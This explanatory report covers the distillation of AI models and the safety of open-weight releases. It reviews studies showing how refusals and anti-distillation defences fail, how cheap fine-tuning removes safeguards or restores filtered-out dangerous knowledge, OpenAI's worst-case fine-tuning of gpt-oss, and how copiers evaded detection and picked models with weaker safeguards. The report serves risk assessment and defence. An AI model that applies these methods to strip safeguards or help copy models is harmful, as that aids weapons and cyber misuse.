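Alpaca's teacher gave plain answers, but newer models first write out a long chain of working, called a reasoning trace. Training on these traces gives a student model examples of how the teacher breaks a problem down.

The best-known examples are the smaller models that the Chinese company DeepSeek distilled from its own DeepSeek-R1 in 2025. Since DeepSeek owned the teacher, this was authorised distillation. The company used about 800,000 selected examples, according to *LLM Encoder vs. Decoder* (2025), about fifteen times as many as Alpaca used. *DeepDistill* (2025) reports that R1 scored 79.8 percent on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition and its 32-billion-parameter student scored 72.6. The scores it gives are 71.5 and 62.1 on a test of advanced science questions, and 65.9 and 57.2 on a programming test. In the same results, a 70-billion-parameter student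 did slightly worse than the smaller one in mathematics and somewhat better in science.

Without the students' scores before training, we can't calculate how much of the gap training closed, but these figures do show that text alone can bring a student close to a strong teacher in subjects where early imitation had failed. *DeepDistill* also reports that a 72-billion-parameter student scored 79.2 percent in mathematics, almost equal to R1, but was still about six points behind it in science. This may be because methods of reasoning pass to a student more easily than the knowledge needed for science questions, which would fit the earlier finding about style and facts. Misuse often requires both reasoning methods and knowledge.

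Students that score well may still not reason as their teachers do. According to *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (2026), students copy the length of a teacher's reasoning without learning when long reasoning is worthwhile. They averaged 0.34 on the paper's measure of "cognitive alignment", compared with 0.53 for the same models before distillation. Such a student may be less reliable on unfamiliar problems, but that may not matter to someone who can try many times.

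Distillation is also rarely the last stage of training. It can be followed by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, compared the two methods on three mathematics tests. Reinforcement learning alone beat distillation alone for almost every model. Because of limited resources, they tried distillation followed by reinforcement learning only on models of up to 3 billion parameters, where the combination beat either method alone.

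Distillation and reinforcement learning complement each other because reinforcement learning can only strengthen successes that occur, and a student that never solves a certain kind of problem gives it nothing to reward. Javaheri and colleagues found that distillation increased the number of problems a student could solve at least once in many attempts, and that reinforcement learning then made it solve them more reliably at the first attempt. Tests run straight after distillation will therefore tend to underestimate what the copy can do after reinforcement learning.

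### What scaling laws predict

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that uses a model's size and amount of training to predict how good it will be. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) presents one for students, based on experiments with models of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters and up to 512 billion tokens. It predicts the student's loss, which measures how badly the student predicts the next token in ordinary text.

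In their formula, the student's loss is the teacher's loss plus a penalty for imperfect imitation:

L_S = L_T + P

P = L_T^(−c₀) × [1 + (L_T ÷ (d₁ × L₀))^(1/f₁)]^(−c₁f₁) × (A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β)^γ

L_S and L_T are the student's and teacher's losses, N is the number of parameters in the student, and D is the number of tokens it trains on. L₀ is the loss the student would reach if it trained on the same number of tokens of ordinary text without a teacher. The other symbols are constants that Busbridge and colleagues estimated from 697 runs. The last factor in P shrinks as the student gets larger or trains on more data. The teacher's size does not appear because it affects the student only through the teacher's loss.

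A student with 1 billion parameters, trained alone on 20 billion tokens, would reach a loss of 2.375. If it is instead distilled from a teacher with a loss of 2.2, the published constants give about 0.134, 0.387 and 2.257 for the three factors of P. Their product is 0.117, so the distilled student would reach 2.2 + 0.117 = 2.317. This closes about a third of the gap between the student trained alone and the teacher, (2.375 − 2.317) ÷ (2.375 − 2.2). The other rows below come from the same calculation with a stronger teacher or with ten times as much data.

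| Training tokens | Teacher's loss | Student trained alone | Distilled student | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 billion | 2.20 | 2.37 | 2.32 | About a third |
| 20 billion | 2.00 | 2.37 | 2.28 | About a quarter |
| 200 billion | 2.20 | 2.20 | 2.23 | None; the student does slightly worse |
| 200 billion | 2.00 | 2.20 | 2.18 | About a tenth |

The stronger teacher produces a better student even though the student closes a smaller share of the gap, so a falling share doesn't prove that copies are becoming less capable. With plenty of data, the student gains little from a teacher or even does worse with one. The formula's predictions can be off by about 1 percent, or 0.02, which makes the exact figures for 200 billion tokens uncertain. The experiments show the same pattern, however.

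Busbridge and colleagues estimate that distillation can bring a 10-billion-parameter student to a loss of 2.2 with about half the computation and half the tokens that ordinary training needs, even counting the computation used to run the teacher. The saving disappears if the student's developer must also train the teacher solely for this purpose. An adversarial copier doesn't have to, because another company has already trained the teacher.

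Past some point, a stronger teacher can also produce a worse student, an effect known as the capacity gap. This effect does not reliably protect the most advanced models from imitation by small ones. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) compared teachers of 14 and 72 billion parameters and found that the effect varied from task to task. Most students improved on their starting point with either teacher.

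A copier can also use a larger student. In *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026), the teacher was a procedure that called a language model many times for each problem. A student with 1.7 billion parameters performed worse than the teacher however long it trained, while one with 4 billion outperformed the teacher. But larger students do not gain more from every method. In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), matching the student's probabilities to the teacher's raised a mathematics test score by 4.3 points for a student with 0.6 billion parameters, but did not raise it for one with 4 billion.

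### Whether refusals pass to the student

When a student model's training data includes refusals, the student learns some of them. The students that Gudibande and colleagues trained on ChatGPT conversations produced less toxic text than they had before this training, and they learned to decline some requests as ChatGPT did.

In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) tested whether a teacher's attitude to harm can pass through data unrelated to safety. They trained two versions of one 32-billion-parameter model to make opposite choices when a business goal conflicts with people's safety. Both versions then answered the same science and mathematics questions, and the researchers kept only correct answers. The data contained no harmful requests or refusals.

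The students still picked up some of their teacher's caution or recklessness. One 7-billion-parameter student chose the safer option in 59 percent of test scenarios after learning from the cautious teacher, but in only 31 percent after learning from the reckless one. A second pair of teachers, built from a different model, had a weaker and less consistent effect. The researchers then tried two kinds of safety training on the students. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers, made them less cautious. Preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour better answers over worse ones, made them more cautious but did not remove the difference between students of reckless teachers and students of ordinary ones.

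The choice of teacher made no consistent difference to how often students complied with harmful requests on two standard tests. This is weak evidence about whether students inherit a teacher's tendency to refuse, because the two teachers refused about equally often. On one of the tests, the reckless teacher complied with 5.5 percent of harmful requests and the cautious one with 5.0 percent.

*Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) comes closer to a direct test. It used teachers that refused nearly every time a hidden trigger appeared in the request. Students that learned from the teachers' text picked up little of this behaviour, while students that learned from the teachers' output probabilities could pick up considerably more. Adversarial copiers normally see only text, the condition in which less carried over. But a refusal that depends on a rare trigger is probably harder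 to pass on than an ordinary one.

Attempts to transfer safety have also had mixed results. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) describes student models that became less safe after training on a teacher's safe responses. The researchers traced much of the damage to borderline examples, and removing these reduced or reversed it. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026), students remained less safe than their teachers even after training on reasoning about safety, and more capable teachers did not always produce safer students.

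Safety may also improve in one respect and worsen in another. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) compared distilled models with ordinary instruction-trained ones. On harmless prompts, the rate of toxic answers rose from 17.7 to 20.3 percent, while the rate of stereotyping more than doubled, from 4.9 to 10.5 percent. In privacy tests, the distilled models protected private information better and refused more often.

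These experiments suggest that copies will not reliably inherit refusals, though some may inherit them. A developer has to test a particular copy to know how it handles harmful requests.

### Making outputs harder to learn from

Some researchers have tried to protect a model by changing its answers so that they still help users but are less useful for training a student model. *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) introduced the first such method for reasoning models. It steers the teacher model towards words that are still plausible but would make poor training material, as estimated with a stand-in student model.

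Its success depends on what the copier does. In *The Distillation Game*, Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) tested it with a 7-billion-parameter teacher and a 3-billion-parameter student, alongside their own less compute-intensive method, Product-of-Experts. They trained some students on the answers as they came and let others concentrate on the more useful ones.

| Test and defence | Teacher's accuracy | Passive student | Adaptive student | Time to write answers |
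|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics, no defence | 87% | 57% | 57% | 1× |
| School mathematics, antidistillation sampling | 82% | 34% | 52% | 2.9× |
| School mathematics, Product-of-Experts | 82% | 39% | 49% | 1.6× |
| Harder mathematics, no defence | 62% | 15% | 15% | 1× |
| Harder mathematics, antidistillation sampling | 61% | 9% | 13% | 3.9× |
| Harder mathematics, Product-of-Experts | 60% | 9% | 13% | 2.3× |

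In school mathematics, antidistillation sampling lowered the passive student's accuracy by 23 points and the teacher's by only 5. The adaptive student lost about 5 points, the same as the teacher. Ordinary users would get less accurate answers, wait almost three times as long for them, and find the reasoning harder to follow, because the method sometimes fills it with repetition. Product-of-Experts preserved more readable reasoning, but users would still notice the loss of accuracy and speed.

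In *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) found that small, realistic changes to what the copier could do reversed the conclusion that antidistillation sampling worked. Under the original test conditions, the defence had lowered a student's accuracy by about 40 percent and the teacher's by 20 percent. Libon and colleagues therefore want evaluators to report how many requests the copier can make, how many different prompts it has, and which features of the service it can use.

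Further training also weakens the defence. Javaheri and colleagues applied antidistillation sampling at three strengths, which lowered the teacher's performance by 10, 30 and 86 percent. The students also performed worse straight after distillation, but after reinforcement learning, those from the two milder settings were almost as good as a student trained on unaltered answers. Only the strongest setting did lasting harm, and it made the teacher too poor to be worth using. The researchers think even a 10 percent loss would be too much for a company to accept, since customers could move to a competitor.

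The researchers found a similar pattern when services show summaries instead of full reasoning, as several commercial ones now do. They trained student models on reasoning reconstructed from the summaries of three closed models. In the two cases where they could make the comparison, these students performed about as well as students trained on the full traces.

*Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) proposes adding a small trained component to the teacher, which avoids running a second model while the teacher writes and aims to keep the reasoning readable. This may reduce the loss of speed and quality for users, but an explanation clear enough to teach a person can usually still teach a student model. Javaheri and colleagues see more promise in examining many related requests together, though they think existing systems of this kind mostly detect copying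 after it has happened.

### From laboratory students to industrial copies

Nearly all of these students are far smaller than the models an AI company would train. Javaheri's team could not afford reinforcement learning on models above 3 billion parameters. The amount of data also differs, as the copying campaigns that Anthropic reported in February involved about 300 times as many exchanges as Alpaca had examples.

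The small experiments are most useful for showing what is possible. If a university team can get past a defence with a simple method and a small student, a well-funded company can probably do so too. Small experiments are also good for isolating causes, because researchers can train the same student twice and change only the teacher.

These experiments are much less informative about how much an industrial copier gains. Results from a small student may understate the gain, since a company can start from a stronger model, collect better data and train for longer afterwards. They may also overstate it, because a weak student has more to learn from any competent teacher than a near-frontier model does, and a company that already has such a model might soon have reached the same ability by itself. Scaling laws do not resolve this, because Busbridge's student models learned from the teacher's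 full probabilities, and the formula predicts general loss rather than skill at any particular task.

Mathematics is convenient for these experiments because a computer can check the answers, which also makes reinforcement learning work well. Computers can also check answers in programming and many cybersecurity tasks, but in much of biology this may take a laboratory experiment. Results from mathematics are therefore a better guide to the copying of cyberattack skills than to the copying of skills for biological weapons.

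In Anthropic's own tests, student models gained clearly less coding and cyberattack skill once its defences were in place. This result is less reassuring because, according to Javaheri and colleagues, Anthropic measured the students straight after distillation, without further reinforcement learning. Such training could make up much of the difference in coding. A more demanding test would continue training a large student as a competitor would, then measure both its dangerous skills and its refusals. Few groups outside the leading companies have the computing power to run such a test.

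## Worst-case tests of models anyone can download

Before OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss in 2025, its researchers trained the model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity, then measured what it could do. Few other groups can afford such a demanding test. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the test and its role in the decision to publish the weights.

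### Why the released version is the wrong one to test

Developers of open-weight models have often reported how many harmful requests a new model refuses. That figure describes the model as released, but anyone who downloads the model can modify it. One of OpenAI's tests covers the stages of creating a biological threat, and human experts score about 20 percent on it. The released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer. After OpenAI's researchers modified the model, it scored higher than the experts. A developer that looked only at the first result would have concluded that the model could not help an attacker.

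The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* comes from Concordia AI, a social enterprise working on AI safety, and Z.ai, the Chinese company that makes the GLM models. It asks developers to assess the most that a well-resourced actor could get out of the weights. The framework describes four levels of skill, from ordinary users who run a model without modifying it to groups with resources comparable to a developer's. Few misusers have such resources, but they may not need them, because they can download models that more capable groups have modified. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) count thousands of open text models that people have modified specifically to disable their safeguards.

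The framework also concludes that an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one, because a closed model's safeguards reduce the risk from a dangerous ability. It cites evidence that the gap between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them widens as models grow. If so, a low score on the released version is less informative for larger models.

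### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

Wallace and colleagues assumed the attacker was a group with technical expertise, good training software, the ability to collect specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. They also assumed the group could not have built a model like gpt-oss from scratch. Such a group is much more capable than a lone criminal, and the researchers gave it another advantage by using OpenAI's own best training methods.

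OpenAI researchers first trained the larger gpt-oss model, which has about 120 billion parameters, to stop refusing requests. Its refusals of unsafe requests fell to nearly zero, while its scores on general tests held steady. The researchers then trained separate versions to be as capable as possible in biology and in cybersecurity. They left out AI self-improvement, the third danger that OpenAI's framework tracks, because gpt-oss was far from the relevant threshold and a little extra training was unlikely to change that.

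The researchers compared the results with those of o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had placed below its "High" level of risk in both fields. In biology, "High" means that a model gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The researchers also used three open-weight models available at the time, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, as the baseline for marginal risk in biology.

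| Test | Modified gpt-oss against o3 | Modified gpt-oss against open models |
|---|---|---|
| Unwritten laboratory knowledge | One point higher | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Long answers on biological threats | Lower | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | Lower | Clearly higher |
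| Four outside biology tests, on average | About equal | 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing |
| Professional-level hacking challenges | Lower | Not compared |
| Simulated network attacks | Both failed unless given hints | Not compared |

The fourth test is the hardest to pass by memorising text from the internet. People with PhDs wrote down 52 procedures they had used in the laboratory that nobody could find online. They then described what would happen if a step went wrong, and the model had to identify the mistake. Even the released gpt-oss beat the other open models on this test, so its lead doesn't depend on the malicious training. On the published protocols, the modified model still fell short of human experts, although the researchers had built training data to target that weakness.

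In cybersecurity, the extra training raised the model's score by less than the margin of error. The researchers trained it on 264 hacking puzzles from competitions and kept the professional-level ones for the final test. Removing refusals could not help, because gpt-oss had never refused these tasks. Web access helped little, since the model did not browse in 74 percent of attempts and found something useful in only 4 percent. Most of its failures were general, such as managing time badly or giving up too early.

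A patient attacker can let a model try again. To estimate how much this would help, the researchers fitted a curve in which the percentage of puzzles solved within k attempts is

100 × (1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)).

Here p is the chance of success on one attempt, and α accounts for a model's tendency to repeat the same failure. If attempts were independent, α would be 1. The fitted curve reaches 75 percent after 367 attempts. Someone searching a program's source code for flaws on a private computer might accept that many failures, but someone attacking a live network would probably set off an alarm first.

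The researchers concluded that gpt-oss might add a small amount of new biological capability but did not substantially advance what open models could do. OpenAI says these findings contributed to its decision to release the weights. The company also considered possible threats and the available safeguards.

### How well the argument holds

OpenAI argues in absolute terms that the modified gpt-oss was no more dangerous than o3, which was below "High". It also argues in relative terms that other open models could already do nearly as much.

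The claim that the modified gpt-oss stays below "High" capability is well supported for cybersecurity, where it scored below o3 and no model could complete a simulated attack without hints. The support is weaker for biology. The modified model roughly matched o3 on the outside tests, so the conclusion depends heavily on how far below "High" o3 was. OpenAI had treated its ChatGPT Agent as "High" in biology and chemistry in July 2025, shortly before gpt-oss was released. The tests also measure steps towards a weapon, mostly through harmless substitutes, and a difference of a few points is weak evidence of whether a novice would succeed in making one.

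Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they had limited training data and used fairly simple tools, so their "worst-case" test may underestimate what a real attacker could get out of the model. The weights of gpt-oss will stay the same, but training methods and the software around models keep improving, so a test before release can estimate only what attackers could do with that year's methods.

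The relative claim has a different weakness, because OpenAI compared a maliciously trained gpt-oss with other open models that had not gone through the same training. Suppose the modified gpt-oss scores 60, and an older model scores 55 as released but would score 59 after similar training. The comparison would then show a margin of 5 points when the true margin is 1. It therefore probably exaggerated what gpt-oss added and understated how dangerous the existing open models already were.

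The margin also depends on when the model is released. By August 2026, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 were tied for first among open models on a general capability index, level with closed models such as Claude Fable 5, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026). If OpenAI had waited until then to release the same gpt-oss model, gpt-oss's margin over other open models would very probably have been zero or negative.

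This creates a problem when many developers use the same rule. Let A₀ be the ability of the best open model today, after hostile modification, and A₁, A₂ and so on the abilities of the models that successively overtake it. The margin of each release is m₁ = A₁ − A₀, m₂ = A₂ − A₁, and so on. Adding them up gives

Aₙ − A₀ = m₁ + m₂ + … + mₙ.

If models become dangerous at 20 points above today's best open model, and every developer accepts releases that score up to 3 points above the best one available, the seventh release can cross that threshold. Wallace and colleagues warn of this and say that developers should consider absolute as well as marginal risk. OpenAI's comparison with o3 did so by setting a ceiling that stays fixed when competitors release better models. A developer that compared its model only with other open models would lose that protection.

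Under the framework from Concordia AI and Z.ai, developers should periodically review whether cumulative gains in ability have changed what they can safely release. But the framework also bases the amount of testing on how a model compares with the most capable closed models, with the lightest checks for models well below them. As closed models improve, a model of any given ability falls further behind and qualifies for lighter checks, even if its ability is dangerous in itself.

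### Who has repeated the test

Few developers seem to have followed OpenAI's example. Casper and colleagues wrote in August 2026 that, to their knowledge, gpt-oss was the only frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported a test of hostile fine-tuning before release. Most of their examples of leading models are from 2025, so their statement is weaker evidence about 2026 models.

Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 at the end of that month. The company said it had added two weeks of safety evaluation because of the model's advanced cybersecurity skills, IT之家 reported, but the announcement did not say what it had tested. Z.ai gave selected security partners access first, then a wider group, and released the weights last. That order gives outsiders a chance to find problems while the company can still delay or cancel the release, but it does not show what the model can do after someone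 retrains it.

In November Z.ai put its name to the framework, which calls worst-case tests under hostile fine-tuning "a necessary step for open-weight release". Z.ai does not appear to have published such a test for GLM-5.3, nor does Moonshot AI for Kimi K3. Either company may have run one privately, but the next developer cannot use an unpublished result as a baseline and must compare a modified model with unmodified ones, as OpenAI had to.

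*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of Anthropic's simulated tests, so the modified version may not be the main concern. The model's licence adds little protection, because it requires a security review only from organisations with annual revenue above $10 billion that want to offer the model as a service.

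Developers of open models have also said little about whom they are guarding against. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* surveyed the safety frameworks of twelve developers in April 2026 and found that the companies that said the most about possible attackers mostly kept their weights private. DeepSeek and MiniMax, two major publishers of open weights, had largely not taken part. Without a stated attacker, a developer has no obvious way to decide how much money and skill to assume in a worst-case test.

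Outsiders can modify a model after its release. Yong and colleagues did this with Kimi K2.5 in April 2026, about three months after Moonshot AI published it, and reported what the modification cost and how much less often the model refused requests afterward. Such studies are useful to governments and to companies that plan to host the model, but they come too late to influence the developer's decision to publish.

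### Protections that training can undo

Worst-case tests are more alarming because most safeguards cannot survive retraining. Bengio, Clare and colleagues report in *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (2025) that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can restore dangerous knowledge that a developer has made a finished model unlearn. Unlearning apparently leaves the knowledge in the weights and only makes it harder to reach.

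According to Casper and colleagues, papers that introduce a defence often claim that it withstands thousands or tens of thousands of training examples, but when other researchers attack the same defences, the best last only several hundred training steps. Each step is one small adjustment of the model's weights. The few defences that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

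*A Few Steps Further* (2026), which argues that these defences erode under continued training, points out that an attacker needs a model that both complies with harmful requests and remains generally useful. A defence succeeds if it prevents either, so damage to the model's general usefulness can be part of the defence. A test that measures only compliance could therefore count an attack as successful even if it left the model incoherent and useless.

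Some of the stronger claims depend on excluding stronger attackers. *Gradient Immunity* (2026) proposes leaving most of a model's weights open while protecting a small safety-critical part, for example by freezing or encrypting it. The paper does not consider attackers who remove, replace or retrain the protected part, arguing that this costs far more than ordinary fine-tuning and that someone with that much money could build a separate harmful model instead. This argument does not cover the attacker OpenAI assumed for gpt-oss, who can afford extensive retraining but not a new model of the same quality.

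### Filtering the training data

Filtering the training data is more promising. In the best-known experiment, reported in *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens of text, some on the full collection and others on filtered versions.

The filter worked in two stages. The first searched each document for a list of terms associated with biological threats. About 91 percent of documents contained too few of these terms to need a closer look. A small language model then classified the rest as documents to keep or remove. The strictest version skipped this second stage and removed everything the word search had caught, between 8 and 9 percent of the documents. Filtering added less than 1 percent to the computation needed for training.

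The researchers measured the result with a standard multiple-choice test of biological knowledge that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. On the original test, always picking the longest answer would score 46 percent, while blind guessing should score 25. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone, and built a second version in which the model never saw the choices side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and their scores in other subjects did not fall.

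The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text, for up to 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as models protected by earlier methods. After harmless training on ordinary encyclopedia articles, the filtered models still lacked the dangerous knowledge, whereas the protection added to finished models quickly failed. This durability is valuable because companies routinely adapt open models and may remove a safeguard without meaning to.

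O'Brien and colleagues think filtering training data works for precise knowledge that appears in relatively few documents. It does much less against tendencies such as writing abuse or agreeing to harmful requests, which a model can pick up from almost anywhere. They also trained models on false information about biological threats, hoping this would work better than leaving the facts out, but it often raised the models' scores.

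OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss was less encouraging. The company had removed some hazardous material from the training data and cut its use of several biology datasets by about half. Wallace and colleagues compared the model with o4-mini, which has similar general ability but was trained without that cut, and found no sign that gpt-oss was worse at biology. One plausible reason is that a model can learn most of what a dataset offers from half of it. Casper and colleagues suspect that the success of filtering depends on the details of how it is done, which are difficult to compare because developers seldom say how much they filtered.

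### When someone supplies the missing knowledge

An attacker can give a filtered model the missing information in two ways. The simpler is to supply it with the request, as a web search does. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on biology papers and gave the models the relevant summary with each one. The filtered models then answered well. Adding a second defence, which disrupts how a model processes dangerous subjects, prevented this until the researchers also fine-tuned the model. No combination of defences withstood both attacks together.

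This failure is less serious when the misuser can already find and understand a document containing the answer, because a model that repeats it adds little. The danger is greater when the task requires combining many papers or noticing what they leave out. A model without background in the subject might do this badly even with a search engine, as human beginners do, but Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this in large models.

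The other way is to train the knowledge into the weights. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) measures what this takes for a specialised kind of model. Protein language models learn from the sequences of building blocks in proteins, much as chatbots learn from text, and biologists use them to predict how a mutation will affect a protein. The team trained models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the training data.

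Filtering viral proteins out of the training data worked as intended at first, and it worked better in larger models. From the smallest size to the largest, the unfiltered models became much better at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins. The filtered models made only 36 percent of that improvement, but 99 percent of the unfiltered models' improvement on other proteins. The researchers then trained the filtered models on the missing viral proteins. Even the largest model regained almost all of the lost ability with less than $80 of computing time.

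Larger models did need more computation to regain a basic measure of skill on viral proteins. The model with 650 million parameters needed about ten times as much as the one with 150 million, and the largest needed three to six times as much as the 650-million model. The cost might become an obstacle for much larger models, but it would have to be far higher to stop the attacker that OpenAI had in mind. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that undoing the protection in *Deep Ignorance* would also cost less than $100 if the attacker already had suitable training text.

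That condition provides most of the remaining protection. Viral protein sequences are largely public and cheap to collect, but text that teaches the practical side of making a weapon is harder to assemble. O'Brien and colleagues point out that the harmless dataset and tests they used had cost more than $200,000, and they expect that collecting good training material could cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and require expert help. Computing remains cheap, so filtering makes data and expertise the main expenses of an attack.

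Copied models could weaken the protection that comes from filtering harmful material out of training data, because an attacker could get such material from another model instead of from human experts. Kaunismaa and colleagues found that a guarded model's outputs can raise an open model's harmful ability, which suggests that some of the material could come from guarded models. A developer that filters its data should therefore still test the model after hostile training, and that training should include the documents the developer removed. Wallace and colleagues did not include the removed documents when they tested gpt-oss, and they list doing so among the changes that might have made the model more dangerous.

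Filtering is also hardest to apply in cybersecurity, where open models have advanced furthest. Attacking a computer system takes much of the same knowledge as programming or defending one, so a developer that filtered out this knowledge would also remove much of what customers want from the model.

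## Reports of distillation campaigns against AI companies

The makers of an open-weight model can train it on a closed model's answers as well as on ordinary text. During 2026, American AI companies and the US government published reports accusing Chinese companies of doing this on a large scale and without permission. These reports are the main public evidence of adversarial distillation outside research experiments. They give many details about the accused companies' requests, but few about how much the companies' models improved.

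### The first accusations

In a memo sent to US lawmakers on 12 February, OpenAI accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of using distillation to "free-ride" on the abilities of American models and of disguising its methods to get around OpenAI's defences (The Deep View, *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning*, 2026).

Eleven days later, Anthropic reported more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed the exchanges to three Chinese companies.

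| Company | Exchanges | Share of the total | Abilities sought |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | About four-fifths | Programming as an agent, using and coordinating software tools |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | About a fifth | Reasoning and tool use as an agent, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, understanding images |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | About 1% | Reasoning, grading answers, rewording politically sensitive replies to suit censors |

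None of these is a weapons skill, although programming and tool use are also useful in cyberattacks. The grading that DeepSeek requested is a different kind of copying from training on a teacher's text. Claude scored answers against a set of criteria, and a company can use such scores as the reward in reinforcement learning. The student then learns from the teacher's scores, without training on the teacher's own answers.

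Anthropic discovered the MiniMax campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Developers therefore can't assume that they will have months after a release before copying begins.

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies reached it through resellers that hold many accounts and mix a distiller's requests with those of other customers. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. The three campaigns averaged about 700 exchanges per account. A busy programmer might produce as many, so Anthropic had to look for patterns across many accounts.

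On 23 April the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued National Security and Technology Memorandum 4 (NSTM-4), which found that foreign entities, mostly based in China, were deliberately distilling AI models on an industrial scale. CNAS, a Washington think tank, described the memorandum as one of the government's first steps against the problem (CNAS, 2026). CNAS worried that Chinese developers were keeping the gains from each American model they distilled just as AI was about to speed up AI research.

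### Three reports in September

On 8 September 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI issued a joint cybersecurity advisory on distillation. The agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax, Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. They thought the Chinese government probably knew about the extraction. They also named specific student models, such as Moonshot's Kimi K3, which they said was distilled from Claude Fable 5.

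The agencies advised American companies to share information about suspicious activity and to subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. Altering answers could harm an innocent customer more than a ban would, because the customer would receive worse answers without knowing it and could not appeal.

Two days later, Anthropic accused seven Chinese developers of distillation in the last chapter of its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) and gave counts for five of them. The daily averages below are calculated from its totals and assume that "between May and July" means all 92 days.

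| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges observed | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | About 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million | About 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | About 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | About 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | About 20,000 |

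Together these come to about 190 million exchanges, nearly twelve times the February total, and Alibaba accounts for four-fifths of them. Anthropic called Alibaba's campaign the largest it had measured. At its peak, the campaign generated almost 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly one exchange per account every 100 seconds around the clock. When Anthropic banned one large group of accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another.

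According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek had also been passing some of their customers' requests to Claude and returning Claude's answers as if their own models had written them. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests this way in one ten-day period. The customers apparently didn't know, and some of the forwarded material was sensitive, including login details for a Russian government database.

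SenseTime and MiniMax, the remaining two of the seven, collected Claude's answers from other people's conversations. SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors. Anthropic says MiniMax used a shell company to set up a reseller that offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, probably to harvest its customers' prompts and the models' responses. Because these requests come from real people seeking help, they look like ordinary use to a developer examining the traffic.

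All the campaigns targeted models available to the general public. Anthropic had seen no attempts to distill Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which only selected partners can use. This supports the idea that a limited release hinders distillation, although copiers may not have needed to try while other strong models were easier to reach.

The case most relevant to misuse involves Zhipu, known outside China as Z.ai. Before it released GLM-5.3, its researchers turned public data on software flaws into hacking puzzles, then collected solutions from the leading model of another American developer, which Anthropic does not name. They used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade the solutions. They had first tried Anthropic's Fable model, but its cybersecurity safeguards spoiled the results, so they gave up on it. Anthropic reports that they chose the other two models specifically because they thought those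 models had weaker safeguards.

Fable's safeguards against misuse also protected it against distillation, but the campaign continued without it. The industry's overall protection depends on the least guarded model that is good enough to teach the skill. GLM-5.3 turned out to be strong in cybersecurity, though that alone doesn't show how much of that strength came from the solutions its makers collected.

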